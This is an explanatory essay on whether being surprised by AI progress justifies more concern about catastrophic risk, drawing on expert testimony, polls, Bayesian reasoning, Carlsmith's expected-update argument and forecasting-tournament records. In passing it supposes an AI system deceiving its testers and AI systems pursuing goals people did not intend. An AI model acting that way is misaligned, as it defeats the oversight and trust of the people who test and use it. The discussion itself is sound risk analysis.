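# Whether being surprised by AI progress is evidence that catastrophic risk deserves attention

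## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) has several times advanced faster than researchers, professional forecasters and the public expected. Some of the people who guessed wrong argue that if experts misjudge how fast AI improves, they may also misjudge how soon it could do harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. They conclude that the probability of such harm ("catastrophic risk") deserves more attention than it gets. This reasoning became common in 2023, after the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then a stronger model, GPT-4. Both products use large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions and write prose and computer code.

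### From surprise to concern

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, began thinking about minds and computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He concluded that machines were hundreds of years from anything like a human mind, so he did not worry, he told Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview. Then computers beat Garry Kasparov at chess and some of the best players at Go, learned to translate, and started writing poetry. The progress "completely caught me off guard", he said, and he compared what was coming to a tsunami. Part of him now thought machines would eclipse people in five years and part of him thought twenty, though he added that he had no way of knowing. He feared extinction, which he found conceivable, but dwelt more on the prospect of humanity becoming a very small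 thing beside something far more intelligent. Speed was part of the harm for him, because he thought the same change might be acceptable if it took centuries.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many others "have been surprised by the giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said he had shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from between a few decades and a century to between a few years and a couple of decades. He had not foreseen how much ability would come from combining methods that were not revolutionary in themselves with far more data and computing power. He argued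 that because progress had exceeded expectations many times in the past decade, one had to ask where it was heading. He worried most about human-level AI arriving within about five years, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need longer than that to prepare.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize with Bengio, left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the technology. WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, which drew on his New York Times interview, reported that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. He had also expected language systems to stay inferior to people, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. His alarm came from extrapolating recent progress. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google,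 Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes his suggestion to compare AI five years ago with AI now, then "Take the difference and propagate forwards."

Someone who had forecast those five years perfectly could still make Hinton's extrapolation and be just as frightened, so it does not depend on anyone having been wrong. But Bengio relied on the errors, and Hofstadter on losing a belief that had kept him calm.

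Polls find similar attitudes among the American public, though they measure different things. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. Larger shares call the pace too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and an Associated Press-NORC poll found 64% in the autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). "Too fast" is a judgement about what pace is desirable, and people can make it without having expected slower progress.

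Some survey respondents give speed as a reason for fear. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults that June, which included an open question about AI's risks and benefits. Among those who explained why they rated the risks high, 17% doubted that people could control AI, and one man wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." His worry is close to Bengio's, that the technology moves faster than the institutions that would have to contain it.

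Surprise cannot explain all of the concern. In September 2026 another Quinnipiac University Poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. If about 51% still found the pace faster than expected, at least a fifth of adults were concerned without having been surprised. The wording of the question also affects the results. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, only 33% saw a *high* risk of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

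### Basic concepts

Hofstadter, Bengio and Hinton each described what they had expected after the event had happened. A remembered expectation is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast, so it helps to have separate terms. From here on, a *surprise* is an outcome that had a low probability in an earlier forecast. *Felt surprise* is the experience of being taken aback, whether or not anyone made a forecast.

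A clear case of surprise involves MATH, a *benchmark*, or fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Its questions come from contests for strong high-school mathematicians, and when it was introduced in January 2021, the best system got about 7% of them right. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which *superforecasters* predicted future scores. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They expected a score of about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best system scored 50%, according to *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence essay on the forecasting record.

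A person can feel surprised even when none of their forecasts has failed. Carlsmith, who has written at length on the risk of AI escaping human control, expected in the abstract that language models would improve quickly, but some part of him was still startled when he first tried one of the new models of 2023. Conversely, someone who gave an event a 2% chance and has since forgotten doing so may feel no surprise when it happens.

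*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 5% chance, about five of them will happen. Those five events are surprising, but they don't show that the forecaster made a mistake. Surprises show that a forecaster was expecting too little only when they happen more often than the stated probabilities imply.

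A *time horizon* measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need, and the horizon is the length at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A system that completes half of the programming tasks that take an experienced programmer an hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour, even if it finishes each task in two minutes. Unlike a benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100%, a time horizon can keep rising as long as researchers keep finding longer tasks to test.

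### The argument in five steps

The argument that surprise at AI progress is a reason for concern about catastrophic risk has several steps, and few of the people who use it state them all.

1. *Forecasts of AI progress were too low.* This holds if people recorded forecasts beforehand and the results beat them more often than calibration allows. The forecasts must also be a fair sample. Journalists seek out experts who have changed their minds, so three famous conversions reveal little about how the whole field had forecast. The direction of error can differ between subjects as well: the experts whom the research group AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected too little of AI in language and too much in robotics and game-playing, according to Planned Obsolescence.

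2. *They will probably be too low again.* For this to follow, whatever caused the earlier errors must still be at work. Forecasters can learn. Someone who has guessed low twice may raise the third guess by enough, or by too much.

3. *So dangerous capabilities may come with less warning.* Warning time is the interval between a recognised sign of a dangerous capability and the harm it could cause. Low forecasts shorten it only if they are low about the dangerous abilities in particular (a system may improve at contest mathematics without becoming any better at designing a pathogen), and only if people rely on forecasts, and not on tests of existing systems, to decide when to act. The time that preparation takes matters as well. A safeguard that needs six years of work will be ready for a capability that arrives in ten years and late for one that arrives in five, even if forecasters had expected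 both in twenty.

4. *So catastrophic risk is higher than people thought.* This requires that preparation really does lower the risk, so that losing some of it does damage. It also requires that the earlier estimate of risk had not already allowed for fast progress. And the same advances must not improve defences by as much as they increase the threat. Someone might learn in the same year that AI is more capable than expected and that it is easier to control than expected.

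5. *So catastrophic risk deserves more attention.* Here the argument passes from fact to priorities. The answer turns on how large the risk is, whether attention would reduce it, and what other problems would go short. A rise from one in a billion to two in a billion is a doubling, and it may change nothing. A risk of one in ten deserved attention before anyone was surprised.

The argument needs all five claims to be true, so each uncertain claim makes it less likely to succeed. Suppose a reader gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, granted the ones before it. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The conclusion can still be true for other reasons if the argument fails. Bengio also based his case on the fact that nobody yet knew how to guarantee that an AI system would do what its designers intended, which would be a reason for concern even if every forecast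 had been exact.

### Two objections

Sceptics hold that people react more to publicity about AI than to its progress. In Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I.* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people become much more scared whenever a technology threatens to change society fundamentally, citing genetic engineering and nuclear energy. The same article blamed science fiction, particularly *The Terminator*, for adding to the fear. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) labelled Hofstadter's change of mind "AI hype" and described him as a prominent recruit to a new niche of "AI doomers".

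Those complaints about fear apply easily to surprise too. ChatGPT made AI salient, meaning that it came readily to mind. Millions of people who had never followed the field saw several years of progress in one week and mistook it for a sudden jump. On this view, their surprise reflects their earlier inattention. The timing and later polling lend the objection some support. Carlsmith points out that by 2020 at the latest, researchers had described how deep learning improved regularly as systems grew, but wide attention came only with ChatGPT. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023, concern about AI causing the end of humanity has risen from 42% to 61% among American liberals and gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same advances, so the advances alone cannot explain why only liberals became more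 worried.

Other evidence fits the objection badly. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter's 2023 remarks amplified things he had been saying in private since at least 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared. The superforecasters made their MATH forecasts in 2021, and the result that proved them wrong came in June 2022, five months before the chatbot's release. Publicity therefore cannot explain their error, although it may explain why a newspaper reader was astonished in 2023.

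Carlsmith, who is himself worried about AI, raises a different objection. He observes that when a company releases a better model, many people who had not been concerned about AI destroying humanity try it and become much more concerned. He grants that this makes sense for anyone who did not expect AI to improve so much so soon. He thinks everyone else could have seen the improvement coming and should "worry, now, accordingly", without waiting to try the next model. He compares them to young men who sign up for a war and would have said beforehand, if asked, that the trenches would be unpleasant and that friends would probably die, but who are still shocked by these things at the front.

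This criticism applies to a researcher who had followed the trend for years but became frightened only on trying GPT-4. Carlsmith argues that such a person worried too late, because anyone who already expects the next model to be more frightening than the last has a reason to be more frightened today. The criticism does not apply to Hofstadter, because he sincerely believed that human-level machines were centuries away.

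## How far a surprising result should change a belief

According to probability theory, how far a person in Hofstadter's position should change their mind depends on how probable the result was under their old view and how probable it would have been under the alternatives.

### Bayes' rule and surprisal

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of *odds*, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another. If a hypothesis has a probability of 20% and its only rival has 80%, the odds are 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

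new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient has an illness, or odds of 1 to 9. A test comes up positive for 90% of people with the illness and 10% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 9 to 9, or a 50% chance. If the test came up positive equally often in sick and healthy people, the ratio would be 1 and the result would not change the odds.

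*Surprisal* measures how improbable an outcome was. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the outcome's probability and is measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits, and each further bit halves the probability again. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad that later happened, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Its surprisal was 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the specialists. The superforecasters' estimate made the result a little less likely than five heads in a row from a fair coin.

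Bits can measure the strength of a belief as well as the strength of evidence, as Arbital's *Shift towards the hypothesis of least surprise* explains. The gap between the two groups' surprisals is 1.9 bits, or a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 in favour of the specialists. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now give the specialists about a 79% chance of being right.

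The superforecasters' 5.4 bits, taken alone, would not have justified any such conclusion, since even well-calibrated forecasters see some of their 2.3% events happen.

### When an improbable event calls for revision

Equally improbable results can change beliefs by different amounts. Nick Bostrom gives an example in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* (2002), a chapter on whether the universe's suitability for life needs an explanation. If a woman wins a lottery with a billion tickets, people aren't suspicious, because somebody had to win. If she wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each, they suspect cheating, although both results had a probability of one in a billion, or about 30 bits.

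The philosopher Paul Horwich offered an account of the difference in *Probability and Evidence* (1982, reissued in 2016). He pointed out that people can reasonably be taken aback by things they had never thought about, such as the moon exploding, so a broken expectation cannot be the whole story. He proposed that an event is surprising only if it casts serious doubt on the beliefs that made it seem improbable. This happens when there is a rival view, unlikely at first but not absurd, on which the event would have been very probable. Bostrom writes the account as four conditions, where E is the event, C the circumstances the person believed in, and K the rival view:

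1. P(E) is close to 0.
2. P(C given E) is much smaller than P(C).
3. P(E given K) is close to 1.
4. P(K) is small, but not too small.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody has fixed the lottery draws for one player, who is equally likely to be any of them. In the billion-ticket lottery, this particular woman has a one in a billion chance of winning whether the draw is honest or not. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her win is no evidence of cheating.

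Now suppose the same thousand people enter all three small lotteries. If the draws are honest, her chance of winning all three is one in a billion. If somebody has fixed all three for one player, her chance is one in a thousand, because any of the thousand could be that player. The likelihood ratio is therefore a million, which raises the odds of cheating from about 1 in 10,000 to about 100 to 1. If the initial chance of cheating had been one in a trillion, three wins would have raised it only to about one in a million. This is why Horwich required the rival view to have a fair probability at the start.

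An improbable AI result is sometimes a reason to revise a belief and sometimes not. The best system scored 50% on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. A score of exactly 50% was improbable on anyone's view, just as any single lottery number is. A score above 20% was improbable only for people who expected slow progress. It was likely if progress was fast, which was not an absurd idea in 2021, so the high score gave those people a reason to revise their view.

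The philosopher George Schlesinger objected that an event can be surprising even when no rival view would explain it. He imagined a tornado that touches down in three places and destroys one house in each. All three houses belonged to the same man, who owned no others. The lack of a tidy explanation seems to make the story more astonishing. David Harker raised a similar objection in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) and proposed a different definition of surprise.

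Dan Baras answers them both in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* by separating the feeling of surprise from a reason to look for an explanation. He imagines that an infallible oracle guarantees a die is fair, and the die then lands on five ten times in a row. Anyone would be amazed, but they should still attribute the result to chance. The tornado likewise causes surprise without giving anyone a reason to think that storms target property owners. Baras's distinction preserves Horwich's account as a guide to when people should revise their beliefs, though the account no longer explains the feeling.

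Baras and Na'aman give a better account of the feeling in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, where they argue that surprise is a fitting reaction to a fact that is both unexpected and significant to the person who learns it. A stranger's lottery win is not surprising, but a close friend's is, even though the odds against each were the same. If they are right, the strength of someone's surprise at AI partly reflects what they have at stake. A good translation program may surprise a professional translator more than it surprises a plumber who had thought it equally likely.

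Bostrom goes further, arguing that calling evidence surprising adds nothing once a person knows how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis and how probable each hypothesis was to begin with. Bayes' rule then determines how probable each hypothesis is now. Baras reads Horwich as agreeing, since Horwich ended up denying that surprising predictions have any special power to confirm a theory. On this view, the feeling of surprise serves as a prompt to do the calculation.

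Bayes' rule can only divide probability among hypotheses that somebody has already thought of, but Baras suggests that an observation can discredit a belief before anyone has a better one to replace it. If a forecaster considered five scenarios for AI and the result was very improbable in all of them, the forecaster should probably conclude that the list was too short, though the rule cannot supply the missing scenario.

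### From faster progress to higher risk

An example with invented numbers shows that a surprise about the speed of AI progress can change beliefs about speed much more than it changes an estimate of risk.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on a path of fast progress and an 80% chance that it is on a slow one. An AI system then achieves something that had a 60% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The person also thinks that catastrophe has a 5% chance if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow.

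| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the result | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of the result | 60% | 10% |
| Probability after the result | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 5% | 2% |

The odds of fast progress start at 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, so the new odds are 6 to 4. The person's probability of fast progress has risen from 20% to 60%.

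Their estimate of the risk moves much less:

- before: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%
- after: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2% = 3.8%

The probability of fast progress rose by 40 percentage points, but the risk is only 3 points higher if progress is fast than if it is slow, so the person's estimate of the risk rises by 40% of 3 points, or 1.2 points. Even if the person became certain that progress is fast, their estimate in this example would rise only to 5%.

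The result in the example was only mildly improbable, with an overall chance of 20%. Even a much more surprising result can greatly change a belief about the speed of progress but only slightly change the estimate of risk. Suppose the person had given fast progress only a 2% chance, and the result had a 60% chance if progress was fast and a 1.1% chance if it was slow. The overall probability of the result would then have been about 2.3%, the same as the superforecasters gave to the Olympiad result. After the result, the probability of fast progress would rise from 2% to 53%, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from 2.1% to 3.6%.

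If a person thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance under fast progress and a 2% chance under slow progress, raising their probability of fast progress from 20% to 60% would raise their estimate of the risk from 11.6% to 30.8%. If they thought the risk was the same at either speed, their estimate would not change. Two people can therefore agree about what a new AI system shows and still disagree about how much more worried to be, because they disagree about how dangerous fast progress is. A result that only bears on speed cannot settle that disagreement. A result might also be direct evidence about danger, for example if the system deceived the people testing it, and the calculation would then need a separate likelihood ratio for that evidence.

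### The expected-update rule

The person in the example could have worked out in advance what they would think if the result did *not* occur. Their probability of fast progress would have fallen from 20% to 10%, and their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 2.6% to 2.3%. The result had a 20% chance of occurring, so the weighted average of their two possible future risk estimates was 0.2 × 3.8% + 0.8 × 2.3% = 2.6%, which was their original estimate.

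Under the *expected-update rule*, a rational person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise today's probability.

Joe Carlsmith bases his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) on this rule, and criticizes people for waiting for the next model before they worry. He begins by explaining that a rational person can sometimes predict which way their opinion will move, although the rule is often misread as saying they never can. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise to 100%. They should not move to 100% yet, because the 1% chance of a fall to zero balances the likely small rise. People who miss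 this may reach 95% as a candidate gains in the polls, then jump to certainty to avoid updating predictably later.

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect new evidence to strengthen what they already believe. Someone who is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election should expect the candidate to do well in tonight's debate, and so should expect to be more confident tomorrow. Similarly, someone who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, perhaps because progress stalls or researchers learn how the systems work inside. If they keep getting more worried instead, that is a warning sign that they may be underreacting, or changing their belief less than the evidence warrants. Researchers can test for underreaction in a long enough series of forecasts.

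Carlsmith's main example is about GPT-6, which in 2023 was a hypothetical future model. He uses "doom" to mean an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their probability today should be:

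0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, their estimate will rise by only 8 points, because they already mostly expected this. If it does not, their estimate will fall by 32 points.

Carlsmith suspects that many people's estimates are not consistent in this way. GPT-6 is distant and hard to picture, so they say 10% without thinking further. Somewhat more careful people might guess 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it is not, which comes to 18%. Then GPT-6 is released, they find it frightening, and they jump to 50%.

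In principle, someone else could profit from that jump. Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, setting aside the difficulty of collecting. Today the careful person agrees to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because they now think it would be worth only $20 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they then think the ticket is worth $50 and have to sell it at a loss.

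He found a similar mistake in his own work. In 2021 he published a report that put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. If nearly all the risk came from such systems, these estimates implied a risk of about 8% given that the systems existed (0.05 ÷ 0.65). So he was predicting that, if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that things would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon raised his 5% estimate to more than 10%, which implies a risk of more than 15% given advanced AI if the 65% stays the same.

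### How much more worried a person can expect to become

Under the expected-update rule, a rational person should also never think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that their probability of catastrophe will rise to *x* times its present value. For example, they should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will double and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

Let *p* be the probability today, and let *c* be the chance that it will later be at least *x* times as large. The cases where it is that large contribute at least *c* × *xp* to the average of the future probabilities, and the rest contribute at least zero, because no probability is negative. The average has to equal *p*, so *c* × *xp* is at most *p*, and *c* is at most 1/*x*.

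The limit also covers the chance of *ever* reaching that level, because the same proof applies to the final probability of a person who stops revising the first time they reach it.

The limit tightly constrains people who give very small probabilities. Carlsmith uses the example of David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk, who once put the probability of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. (Thorstad later called even that too high, and he doubts that such estimates make sense at all.) Anyone who holds that number must think there is at most a 1-in-50,000 chance that they will ever reach 1%. If an impressive new model does bring them to 1%, they should have given a model like that at most a 1-in-50,000 chance of appearing. If they had thought it more likely than not, its arrival could not even double their estimate. The essayist Scott Alexander has similarly argued that dramatic events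 in general should change few minds if people had already allowed for them.

Carlsmith makes the same argument about academic respectability. Some sceptics keep their estimate below 0.1% because nobody has published the case for AI risk in a leading scientific journal. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next decade, and that it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. By the same reasoning, someone who is 99.99% certain of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

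In some cases, a person who thinks disaster unlikely should still expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a woman in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign after one mile telling her so. If there is one, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. She therefore puts her chance of dying at 80% of 10%, or 8%. But she is also 80% confident that she will see no sign after a mile, and that her estimate will then rise to 10%.

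Her worry rises predictably and rightly, even though she thinks throughout that she will probably live. Her initial estimate of the risk still equals the average of her possible later estimates, because there is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her risk will drop to zero.

Someone might similarly think that very advanced AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of disaster, and that nobody will be able to tell beforehand whether the risk is real. Each year that AI research doesn't stall should make them somewhat more worried, like another stretch of river without a sign. But the increase is limited, and the woman in the boat can only go from 8% to 10%. If she passes the place where the sign should have been and concludes that she has a 50% chance of dying, she has either learned something about the size of the waterfall or made a mistake. On Carlsmith's 2021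 figures, the arrival of advanced AI alone could raise his estimate from 5% to about 8%. His estimate actually rose above that, years before any such arrival.

The example also depends on the woman having no early clues. If she could hear from upstream whether the waterfall was large, she would probably hear that it was small, and her worry might fall before she reached it. Carlsmith expects that people will get at least some such clues about AI.

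He does not want people to use these limits as an excuse to keep a bad estimate. He says that in 2021 he should have thought it less than 50% likely that his 5% estimate would double. He writes that he may have received enough evidence to justify the change, or the first number may have been wrong, in which case it is best "to just say oops". People often state very small probabilities without having thought them through. He imagines someone who, when pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. This ten-billion-fold increase shows only that the person was making up numbers.

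### Trusting a future fear

The rule leaves open whether a person's future reaction is worth trusting. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self because that self will have more information, and because he thinks some things are hard to grasp from a distance. A journalist may have an accurate count of the casualties in a war, he writes, but he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means. If he met a very advanced system and found it less frightening than he had expected, he would also take that as a reason to have worried less.

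Carlsmith himself gives a counterexample. A man with a phobia of flying knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, but he should not raise his estimate today. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the view from a distance or the view up close is a judgement call.

The likelihood ratio can help with that judgement, because an expected fear can be assessed like any other piece of evidence. The passenger will panic whether or not the plane is safe, so his panic has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence that the plane is unsafe. The expected-update rule doesn't require him to adopt that fear in advance, since the rule covers only beliefs that respond properly to evidence. The same is true of someone who knows that any fluent, lifelike AI would unnerve them, dangerous or not. But someone who would be alarmed to see a model deceive its testers, and relieved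 to see it behave honestly, has a fear that depends on the facts and should allow for it in advance.

Carlsmith's doubts about his own 5% are harder to classify. His figure of 8% already assumed that advanced AI existed, so learning that it existed could not be what would frighten him. He expected to understand better what he had been assuming. That might improve his estimate, since someone who has never seriously pictured such a machine may have overlooked ways it could do harm. But the soldier in his comparison knows better than the journalist how terrible a death is, and has no better idea of how many people will die. The comparison is therefore a good reason to trust a later self about how bad a catastrophe would be, but a weaker reason to trust that self about how probable one is. Accident statistics show that the calm estimate of the danger of flying is right, but there are no such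 statistics for AI catastrophe to show whether the calm person or the frightened one is closer to the truth.

Seeing something up close can also make people too relaxed. Carlsmith notes that when an AI system does what people had long feared, such as finishing a two-hour coding interview in four minutes, they may decide it cannot be the frightening thing they had in mind, because their everyday lives haven't changed. On some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others he finds the case for doom suspiciously specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate of the risk depends on which part they are thinking about.

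Someone whose worry swings like this will hold different estimates at different times in the future, and the expected-update rule requires averaging over all of them, including the calm ones. It would also help to write down beforehand which observations would raise the estimate and which would lower it. The nervous flyer could list a strange noise from the engine or a warning from the pilot, but he would have no reason to list sitting down in his seat.

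## What forecasters expected and what happened

The argument starts from the claim that forecasts of AI progress were too low. Superforecasters, AI researchers and members of the public have recorded many forecasts since 2016, and enough of these can now be checked to test the claim. Most forecasts about language model benchmarks were too low, but forecasts about robots, computing hardware and how much AI helps programmers were often too high.

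### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt ran his contest in mid-2021 with superforecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Two of its six questions were about language models. One was the MATH question, and the other was about MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Random guessing scores about 25%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 44%. The superforecasters expected 57% by June 2022. The best system scored 68%, which they had thought very unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence.

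The superforecasters' error on MATH was larger. They predicted a best score of 13% and the actual figure was 50%, but that result came from a single paper published on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the same paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, their forecast would have been slightly too high.

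The forecasters had also predicted a score of 52% for 2025, and AI came within two points of that three years early. Steinhardt had found the 52% forecast hard to believe. He wrote in 2021 that the top of his own range might have been below 50%, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

He did much better the next year. In mid-2022 he recorded forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. His median forecast was therefore slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Two questions are not much evidence, but they show that at least one forecaster corrected his error within a year.

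### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a larger test from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

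Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

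| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these percentages are the chances that each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a forecaster whose range was centred on the right benchmark score would have given about 50%. The experts were close to that on QuALITY. Their probabilities were too low on MATH and MMLU, but a one-in-four outcome is not very surprising. Only the Olympiad result was a real surprise to them. The superforecasters were less accurate on all four questions.

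The superforecasters' errors are harder to excuse because they could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after the best MATH score had jumped to 50%. They therefore had the chance to learn from the previous year's contest.

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

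Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute also tested a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. So people who underestimated AI were not underestimating change in general.

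The participants also predicted how much the most expensive training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) would cost in 2030. Both groups predicted roughly $100 million to $180 million. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence essay found in the tournament's full report that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that essay in 2023 with help from Kelsey Piper, thought these figures were far too low and predicted that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Her forecast may have been too high, but this is hard to check because AI companies rarely publish their costs. Even the amount of computing power used in the largest runs is uncertain. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no company had done a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's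 GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but said they were extremely unsure.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks. According to Planned Obsolescence, the answers to her 2016 survey were fairly well calibrated overall, though the researchers underestimated progress on language and overestimated it on robotics and games. Programming also advanced faster than they expected. They thought AI would write simple sorting programs in Python in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

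Grace surveyed 738 researchers again in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They expected that AI was years away from writing a good high-school history essay or answering factual questions better than an expert who could search the web. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

Another survey followed in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared answers on 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys. On average, the date by which researchers gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible moved one year earlier. The equivalent date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving only from 2061 to 2060 over the previous six years.

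These shifts do not measure error directly, since nobody knows yet when such machines will arrive. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, the half of respondents who gave a probability for each of several future years put the 50% point for such machines 34 years away, while the half who gave a year for each of several probabilities put it 17 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% point was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

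The comparison with 2016 gives less support to the idea that researchers always underestimate AI progress. Respondents to the later survey gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. Slower progress in games and robotics probably explains some of this shift. Respondents may also have read the questions more strictly, because Grace and colleagues repeated the 2016 tasks even if AI could arguably do them already.

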